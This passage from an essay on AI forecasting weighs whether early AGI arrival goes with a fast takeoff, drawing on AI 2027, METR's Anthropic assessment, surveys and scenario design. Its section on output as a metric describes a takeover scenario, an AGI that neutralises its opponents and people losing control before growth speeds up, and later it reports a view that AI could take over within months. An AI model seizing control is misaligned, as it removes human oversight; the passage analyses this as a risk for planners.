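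Even if early arrival doubles the chance of a steep takeoff, most steep takeoffs can still come late. Suppose that a tenth of all runs reach the superhuman coder in 2027. Only about a fifth of the runs with a *b* below 0.7 would then be early (0.35 × 0.1 / 0.17), and the other four-fifths would reach the milestone after 2027. Early runs would have to make up about a quarter of the total before most steep takeoffs were early, and Lifland thought there was only about a 20% chance of even an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. On these figures, a fast takeoff is more likely to come late than early, though a designer who hears that fast takeoffs go with early arrival might reasonably conclude the opposite.

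Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, wasn't sure that the model was right to link earlier arrival with a faster takeoff rather than a slower one. This was partly because he thought a compute overhang should make a late takeoff extremely fast. He also trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival time, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters.

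A slowdown in chip supply could support either view. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow a lot in the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer. A takeoff in the 2040s would get less help from new chips, because their number would be growing slowly. But it would start with a much larger stock of chips, which is what Kokotajlo had in mind. Which effect is bigger depends on how well extra copies of an AI can divide up research that has to wait for experiments.

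### Reading takeoff speed from two medians

Scenario designers often take arrival and takeoff from published forecasts, and they can easily go wrong by subtracting one median arrival date from another to get takeoff length. Lifland told AXRP that his median was about 2032 for the Automated Coder and about 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. His median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years.

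The gap between two milestones' median dates can differ from the median wait between them because both the arrival time and the wait have long tails. In a small example, the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2036, with equal chances, and the next milestone follows after one year, one year or ten years, also with equal chances. The median arrival is 2032 and the median wait is one year, but across the nine equally likely combinations, the median date for the next milestone is 2037. Subtracting the median dates therefore gives five years for a step that usually takes one.

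Sorting forecasts into fast and slow by subtracting median arrival dates can mislead. Lifland's median for superintelligence was about 2036, four years after his median for the Automated Coder, but his stated median for the takeoff between them was two years. He also gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more, so a scenario set without slow takeoffs would misrepresent his view even though his median is short.

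### Different inputs for each stage

Thomas Kwa built a much smaller model for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. The central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more attention:

speed-up of research labour = 1/(1 − *f*)

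The speed-up is 2 when AI can do half the tasks, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. The faster labour improves algorithms, which raises effective compute, which raises *f*, the share of tasks AI can do. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a hundredfold speed-up in labour doesn't make progress a hundred times as fast. Kwa drew most parameters independently, so the model includes no general assumption that some kinds of progress go together.

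Kwa describes this as a model of arrival, not takeoff. The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, whereas in the AI Futures Model, the speedup in research after AI has automated coding comes from superhuman taste. Two forecasters could agree on all of Kwa's parameters while one expects a takeoff of six months and the other six years. Kwa notes that if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the model suggests.

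The two models together show which inputs matter where:

| Input | Effect on arrival | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially | Very large in the AI Futures Model | No direct effect after the Automated Coder |
| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Probably small | Very large |
| How quickly new ideas get harder to find | Large in Kwa's model | Large, because it raises *b* |

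According to METR, the first of these can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considered that far too sensitive, given how poorly time horizons are defined for very capable AI, and left them out. Lifland considered research taste the most important parameter for whether takeoff is fast, but said in the interview that nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI acquires it as it becomes more capable.

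Only the last input in the table is a common cause of arrival time and takeoff speed. If ideas quickly become harder to find, research slows down both before and after AGI. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the arrival date depended most on this input and on how much more capable AI has to become to automate each further share of the work. So the common-cause argument has a firm basis, but much of the uncertainty about each variable comes from inputs that hardly affect the other.

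Later revisions of the AI Futures Model changed arrival dates and takeoff assumptions largely separately. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), faster progress in coding brought the forecasters' arrival dates forward by more than a year, while Kokotajlo made only minor changes to the takeoff parameters. Later in 2026, the project began simulating the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less common, and the training delay has little to do with when AI automates coding.

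### Building the link into a scenario set

A scenario set can represent a link between arrival time and takeoff speed in three ways. Designers can keep all four combinations but weight them unequally, drop the combinations they consider least likely, or branch on the shared cause.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 40% chance that AI helps AI research a lot. If it does, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and takeoff has a 70% chance of lasting a year or less. If AI helps only a little, those chances fall to 10% and 40%, respectively. Apart from this shared cause, arrival time and takeoff length are independent.

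| Combination | AI helps a lot | AI helps a little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 22% | 2% | 25% |
| Early and slow | 10% | 4% | 13% |
| Late and fast | 6% | 22% | 27% |
| Late and slow | 2% | 32% | 35% |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancies.) The link is fairly strong, since takeoff is fast in 65% of early futures and 44% of late ones.

Unequal weights are the simplest choice. The designer publishes the four totals next to the stories, and readers can replace them with their own. The link changes each weight by only about 5 percentage points. Without it, but with the same overall chances of early arrival and fast takeoff, early arrival with fast takeoff would get 20% instead of 25%, and late arrival with fast takeoff would get 32% instead of 27%. But the weights don't explain why early arrival and fast takeoff go together, so readers won't know how to revise them when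 they learn something new.

Dropping any of the four combinations here would be a mistake, even though it would save space. A designer who kept only "early and fast" and "late and slow" would cover 60% of the probability and leave out "late and fast", which is more likely than "early and fast". Dropping a combination makes sense when its probability is tiny, but that would require a much stronger link between arrival time and takeoff speed than either model supports. Neither Davidson's odds nor the share of runs with a low *b* comes close to ruling out any of the four.

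A scenario set can branch first on the shared cause, how much AI helps with AI research, and then on when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. Qureshi's scenario tree for Convergence Analysis branches this way. A designer with room for four stories could write both early ones on the branch where AI helps a lot and both late ones on the other, since those are the branches where most of their probability lies. Each story would then include an explanation of its date and speed.

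Branching also helps planners decide what to watch. If they learn in 2028 that AI is making research several times as fast, they can move to the left-hand branch, where "early and fast" has a 56% chance and "late and slow" has 6%. Choosing which cause to branch on is difficult. A tree that branched on the width of Davidson's gap would put early arrival and slow takeoff on the same branch, while one that branched on whether AGI depends on a missing idea might put late arrival with a fast takeoff. Designers who think two of these causes are important need to branch on both, which produces four branches before any dates are added.

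On the same figures, if 2030 passes without AGI, planners should lower their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 52% to 44%. That drop is hardly enough to justify abandoning preparations for a fast takeoff.

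## The objection that arrival has no clear date

A grid of arrival time and takeoff speed needs a date for arrival. Some people doubt there will be one, because AI improves gradually, and faster at some skills than at others. If they are right, the writer of a scenario has to choose the date arbitrarily, and the two variables describe a single path before and after that date.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates the problem. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closing the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were very uneven.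 It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against an arrival date in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could miss the explosion, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once, whereas they expect AGI to have no visible threshold and no immediate effect. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

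- Some definitions concern AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work. These depend on how society uses the system, so nobody can check them in a laboratory.
- Others require humanlike understanding or reasoning inside the system, which is hard to observe.
- The most common kind sets a score on a benchmark, and developers can then build AI that beats the benchmark without being much use elsewhere.

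Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only identify AGI in retrospect, and that a company announcing it gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. Their argument is persuasive about AGI, but it doesn't apply equally to every milestone. They accept that self-improving AI might be possible, want early warning of it, and point out that it could come long before or long after AGI. These points are a reason to define arrival by what AI can do in AI research.

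### One path, several takeoffs

If a writer chooses an arrival milestone that falls a year later on the same path to superintelligence, takeoff becomes a year shorter.

*AI 2027* shows this well because it dates several milestones on one path. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define a superhuman coder as AI that does the best human coder's job in AI research faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the best researcher's whole job, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human researcher. In the scenario's "race" ending, superintelligence follows in December 2027. The table counts from April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*.

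| Milestone chosen as arrival | Date in the story | Months until arrival | Months of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 23 | 9 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 28 | 4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 31 | 1 |

Each pair adds up to 32 months. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, implies another pair in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

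All of these count as early and fast, so the choice of milestone might seem harmless. But Kokotajlo and Lifland also published a forecast, separate from the story, of what would follow a superhuman coder in March 2027. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028. That makes a takeoff of 13 months, which is slow by the one-year cut-off. Counting from their median date for the superhuman AI researcher, July 2027, gives about nine months, which is fast. (The second figure is only rough, because it subtracts one median from another.)

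The choice of milestone matters most near the start of a takeoff, when progress is slowest. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take people working without AI's help or more computing power. Their medians were about four years from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, 19 years from there to superintelligent researcher, and 95 years for the last step. Counting from the second milestone instead of the first therefore leaves out about 3% of the research but five of the story's nine months. AI makes algorithms improve only five times as fast at the first milestone, compared with 25 times at the second and 250 times at the third. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the first two milestones would fall on the same day.

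On a slower path, the choice of milestone can change a scenario's row as well as its column. Suppose that AI meets a mild definition of AGI in mid-2029, fully automates AI research in January 2032 and becomes superintelligent in July 2032. A writer who counts from mild AGI could call this early and slow, with a three-year takeoff, while one who counts from full automation could call it late and fast, with a six-month takeoff. If many writers described this path using different milestones, earlier arrivals would go with slower takeoffs in their forecasts. The overhang argument implies the same pattern, so anyone who finds it in published forecasts should first check that the forecasters meant the same thing by arrival.

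### Milder definitions of AGI

Ajeya Cotra thinks something like this does happen. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do. Someone who dates AGI to 2027 and superintelligence to 2033 seems to expect a six-year takeoff. But if that person thinks it will take until 2031 for AI to do all the cognitive work people can do, then defining AGI by that stricter standard gives a two-year takeoff.

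In another Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, Cotra says the term "practically begs to be watered down" now that language models are so general. Her example of what Claude Opus 4.5 still couldn't do is managing a profitable vending machine.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some people who expect AGI in 2030 still think the world will change by 2050 about as much as it did between 2000 and 2025. She sees a pretty good chance of something more like 10,000 years' worth of progress. Asking forecasters to date several concrete milestones would help separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about what will happen, because forecasters who agree on everything except the date of "AGI" disagree only about what the term means.

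### If the takeoff has already started

Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, citing AI tools that help researchers find new insights and build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said AI's economic value was already paying for more data centres. He expected progress to follow "one smooth curve" without a break, which looks vertical when looking ahead and flat when looking back.

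Taken literally, this would reduce the grid to a single variable. If arrival is dated to June 2025, every scenario belongs in the early row. The *AI 2027* story would have a takeoff of 30 months and count as slow. Scenarios could then differ only in the date of superintelligence.

That makes June 2025 a poor milestone, but Altman could still be right about the feedback. AI can speed up research before arrival, as it does in most of the models already described, and a designer can treat that speedup as one cause of the arrival date.

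Arrival can also have a date when progress is smooth. A child grows smoothly and still reaches 150 centimetres at some point. Smoothness does imply that nothing special need happen on that day, and that 149 centimetres would have served just as well as the threshold.

In July 2026, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which machine intelligence overtakes people's, but he gave no criterion for identifying that point. Nobody can therefore tell whether his 2025 and 2026 statements refer to the same threshold. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also interviewed Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed that the singularity had arrived because AI was not yet setting its own goals or able to sustain itself.

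### Why output is a poor substitute

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues against using world output to date arrival or judge takeoff. Governments already measure output, so a designer could answer the objection by dating arrival at the first clear acceleration in growth, and could then judge takeoff by what growth does next. But in Kokotajlo's view, the date that matters for arrival is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come years before or after output accelerates.

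Loss of control could come before faster growth because gaining power may be easier than transforming an economy. Faster growth requires new products, factories and cheap AI in many industries. A takeover might need only one very expensive system, or a few people using it, and the system might only have to persuade those in charge to keep ignoring its critics. If people lose control in 2029 and growth doesn't accelerate until 2033, a planner who dates arrival by output would classify this scenario as late arrival and prepare for it four years too late.

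Kokotajlo also offered a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The British population, for instance, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the history was weaker evidence for his view than he had thought. His main argument still holds, because it rests on growth and a takeover requiring different things.

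Output can also mislead about takeoff speed, and Kokotajlo gives an example in each direction. In one, the first AGI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, which is too expensive to change the economy much, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though people lost control near the beginning. In the other, useful AI takes years to spread through the economy, and everyone has plenty of warning. Research then accelerates so sharply that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between, so the takeoff is fast by the same test.

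Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by conditions leading up to the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures come first, how many different AI systems and projects there are, and how worried people are. These are closer to what a safety planner cares about. But he admits that they don't make a precise definition, and people might recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Neither these conditions nor the point of no return would help much in dating a scenario.

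### What a stated milestone restores

The best reply to the objection is to pick one concrete milestone, define it and use it in every scenario of the set. Arrival and takeoff can then vary separately, even if another designer would have picked something else. In this comparison, the second path is invented:

| Path | Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
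| *AI 2027* | March 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| Invented alternative | March 2027 | December 2031 | April 2032 |

If the superhuman coder marks arrival, both paths arrive in the same month, but one takeoff lasts nine months and the other about five years. If the superhuman researcher marks arrival, the paths arrive more than four years apart, and both takeoffs last four months. The same difference between the two futures therefore counts as a difference in takeoff speed under the first milestone and in arrival time under the second.

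Any finding about arrival and takeoff therefore holds only for the milestone used to measure them. For example, a link between early coding automation and a fast takeoff might weaken or disappear if takeoff is measured from AGI instead. Designers can make their scenarios easier to reuse by dating several milestones in each one, as *AI 2027* does, so that readers can choose which milestone to measure from.

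### Milestones that people could observe

A scenario writer can decide when a milestone happens, but planners who want to know which scenario they are in have to observe it.

Some of the most precisely defined milestones would be hard for outsiders to observe. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full definition of a superhuman coder requires that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company could test this, but AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* dates the milestone to when the leading company develops such a system internally, and the company might tell nobody. The Automated Coder milestone is even harder to observe because the AI Futures Project defines it by whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and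 no company is likely to test this.

Forecasters therefore look for indicators. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares three. Time horizons are the easiest to measure, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability. The project's forecasters prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help, because they have a clearer idea of what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder.

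They are much less sure of the current level. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a target of 20, with the uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. That quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Staff at Anthropic, who may well overestimate, reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With everything else unchanged, starting from 4 gives an Automated Coder in about 13 months, and starting from 1.04 gives one in about 44. People who agree on the milestone and the trend can therefore still differ by two and a half years because they disagree about the current uplift.

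OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in a similar question. Under terms quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Microsoft was to keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an independent expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel can set a date for AGI without making the concept any clearer. In April 2026, the companies agreed on a licence for models and products through 2032 and payments through 2030. OpenAI (2026) praised the new agreement's "greater predictability" in its announcement. Brockman has since confirmed that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract.

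Cotra suggests using a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories and power plants to keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every person died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The milestone is far more concrete than AGI, but she still expects an ambiguous period in which people do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

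| Milestone | How observable it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company declares AGI | Public, with an exact date | The company chooses the standard |
| AI reaches a set benchmark score | Public, if testers fix the set-up in advance | The score may mean little outside the test |
| Automated Coder | Visible mainly inside the company, and partly hypothetical | Outsiders depend on disputed indicators |
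| Self-sufficient AI population | Mostly visible, because it needs physical industry | Probably comes too late to start preparing for takeoff |
| World output accelerates | Public, after a delay | May follow the point of no return |

Although the Automated Coder is hard to observe, it seems the most useful milestone in the table for a scenario set about takeoff, because it comes just as AI research is likely to accelerate. The AI Futures Project gives a related reason on its *About Us* page for starting its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the scenario, just after a company has built a superhuman coder. The project thinks major government intervention is unlikely before AI automates research engineering, and expects governments to consider extreme moves afterwards.

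Planners who use such a milestone should expect to date it only within a range. If the evidence puts the Automated Coder somewhere between January and December 2029, and superintelligence arrives in June 2030, takeoff lasted between 6 and 17 months. Arrival would clearly be early, but even in hindsight planners could not tell whether takeoff was fast or slow.

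## What surveys, revised forecasts and measured progress show

A model may link arrival time and takeoff speed only because of its designers' assumptions. Surveys, revised forecasts and measurements of AI progress could help check this link, but so far they have provided much better evidence about arrival time than about takeoff speed.

### Surveys that ask about both

In a survey published in 2016, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the same people about arrival time and takeoff speed. They invited 549 people, including conference participants and the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. Respondents first gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040. Then, assuming such AI existed, they estimated how likely AI was to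 greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for 30.

The typical respondent therefore gave a takeoff of one year or less at most a 10% chance. The most-cited researchers expected arrival in 2050, about a decade later than the whole sample, and a slower takeoff, with medians of 5% and 50%. This fits the view that later arrival goes with a slower takeoff, but general scepticism about AI would produce the same pattern.

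Medians also can't show whether respondents' arrival dates are related to their takeoff estimates. Suppose three people predict arrival in 2030, 2040 and 2060, and their probabilities of a fast takeoff are 5%, 10% and 40%, in some order. The medians are 2040 and 10% whether the person who said 40% predicted 2030 or 2060. Finding a link requires the correlation across respondents, which isn't among the survey's headline results.

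Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research. A majority gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. But the answers about arrival depended heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project points out that the median date was 2047 for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, although machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. The answers also shifted a lot depending on whether researchers estimated the chance of arrival by a given year or the year when it would reach a given chance. It would be rash to use such unstable answers to tell a one-year takeoff from a five-year one.

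Forecasting platforms give narrower date ranges, but mostly for the arrival of AGI. In December 2025, an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, but this estimate does not cover takeoff speed.

A better design is to ask what would follow if AI reached some milestone. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, came close to this. Eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. The median estimates were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, assuming that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The weaker assumption that AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks gave them little new information, because many already expected that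 by 2027.

Most of these 18 people thought a threefold speed-up unlikely in the period they were considering, even with AI that good at research, so they evidently didn't think that capable AI researchers guarantee a rapid acceleration. But the sample is tiny, and a threefold speed-up is different from superintelligence within a year.

Researchers could test the link between arrival time and takeoff speed directly by asking survey respondents how likely a takeoff of a year or less would be if AGI arrived in 2028, and how likely if it arrived in 2040. Someone who answers 60% both times sees no link. Answers of 60% for 2028 and 30% for 2040 would fit the common-cause argument, and the reverse would fit the overhang argument.

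### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts four times since *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so readers can check whether the same forecasters change their estimates of arrival time and takeoff speed together.

The AI Futures Project's first revision, that December, forecast both a later arrival and a slower takeoff. With median parameters, the project's new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 or September 2028 in two versions of the old one. The median takeoff also became longer, though the new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. The two changes had mostly different causes, although a single pace variable would also have produced a later arrival and a slower takeoff. The project attributes about two years of the five-year delay to AI helping less with research before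 the milestone. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments account for about a year each. The longer takeoff came mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste. Changes in modelling moved the forecasts more than new evidence about AI did, so this revision is weak evidence about the technology.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both thought METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one.

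Kokotajlo's remaining wait for the Automated Coder fell by more than a third, but he made only minor changes to his takeoff forecast, which sped it up slightly. If a single pace variable had set both, his median takeoff would have fallen from about a year and a half to around eleven months. According to the AI Futures Project, the medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. The medians for the Automated Coder moved roughly as far, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

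The August revision was more mixed. It moved arrival dates slightly earlier. The new allowance for training time made takeoffs somewhat slower, while Lifland's higher estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves had the opposite effect. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, adjusted takeoff by hand. In a quarter of simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence.

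In the same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%. That 75% is based on events before takeoff, and the pace afterwards could be quite different, so it doesn't justify stretching the story's nine-month takeoff to twelve months.

Scenarios go out of date faster than their writers can revise them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, and had moved somewhat later by publication. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making its takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work, so they made few such changes. A designer who borrows dates from a scenario should check whether its writers still believe them.

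These revisions come from a few colleagues who share a model that builds in part of the link between arrival time and takeoff speed. They show that forecasters can change their estimate of one without changing the other much, but they can't show how the two are related in the world.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The fourth revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people there, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

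The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

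The measured trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, but the unreleased models rule that out.

METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a factor of 1.7 for AI alone.

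### What a speed-up means for arrival

Suppose, using an invented figure, that at the end of 2026 a milestone was seven years away at the old pace of progress. Doubling that pace would move its arrival from the end of 2033 to mid-2030, which counts as early. METR's range runs from 1.3 times the old pace, which gives the spring of 2032, to 3 times, which gives the spring of 2029, so even this direct evidence may not settle which row of the grid applies. The measurement also covers well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at work with vaguer goals.

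The assessment surprised the AI Futures Project. Even Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now all the forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They used several methods:

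| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff members' estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

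All of these are estimates of arrival time. Lifland and colleagues also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, an assumption that already settles most of the question of takeoff speed.

### Why takeoff is harder to infer

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence for earlier arrival and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. An explosion depends on whether the feedback loop from AI into AI research is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating when computing power stays fixed. Anthropic's computing power has not stayed fixed, and people still do part of the work, so the current speed of progress reflects more than the strength of that loop.

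A single measurement of the speed can't show how the loop will develop either. The first doubling of research speed might take six months whatever the value of *b*, the length of each doubling relative to the last, so someone who measures only that doubling can't tell whether the fifth will take six weeks or a year.

A second measurement of the speed-up helps refine the forecast. When Lifland and colleagues required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 by November, their model's dates for the superhuman AI researcher moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating even faster.

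Filtering runs this way can also change a takeoff forecast indirectly. In the median run that survives the first filter, AI has already matched a typical researcher's taste by September 2026. Better taste makes the superhuman AI researcher arrive earlier, and in this model it also drives much of what happens afterwards. The measurement therefore affects the takeoff forecast only through the model's assumptions about taste.

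The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Someone who put that chance at 50%, and the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 70%, would expect the expert-beating AI to follow within the same year in about 71% of the futures where the superhuman researcher arrives. That is a rapid sequence, although this AI would still fall short of superintelligence. Most of the post concerns when the superhuman researcher will arrive, and the published range doesn't show how much of the change comes from a revised estimate of the gap between the two milestones and how much from an earlier start.

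Others drew conditional conclusions about takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but expected far more general AI to follow quickly once one exists. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. That would come before any four-year doubling of world output, the event that defines a slow takeoff in Christiano's terms.

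### Is AI causing the speed-up?

Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, raises the most detailed objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. One is that the assessment only concerns the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines think the next step, to AI that beats experts in every field, will have to wait for data from outside AI research, so METR's measurements give them no reason to change their minds.

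More computing power for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration. METR did not rule this out, although it found that faster growth in computing power for training explains little. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic has increased this computing power, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments.

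If the two effects multiply, a total speed-up of 1.9 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else, so AI could still be the larger cause. If the true total is 1.4, only about 1.13 is left. The cause makes little difference to the arrival date while the growth lasts, since extra chips and extra help from AI both bring it forward. It matters much more for takeoff speed, because help from AI can compound, while a company's supply of chips is limited.

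Tadepalli also doubts the largest estimates of AI's help. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast at their own work. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a labour speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This comparison probably understates AI's help, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Still, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 12, there is little agreement about how strong the loop is today.

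More data may not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau as AI does more of the research. The two sides make different assumptions about how that research works, so they can interpret the same measurements differently. If Anthropic's pace doubled again in 2027, almost everyone would expect an earlier arrival. But someone who thinks the last steps need slow experiments or scarce data could accept the new measurement and still expect a takeoff of many years.

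## How plans differ across the four combinations

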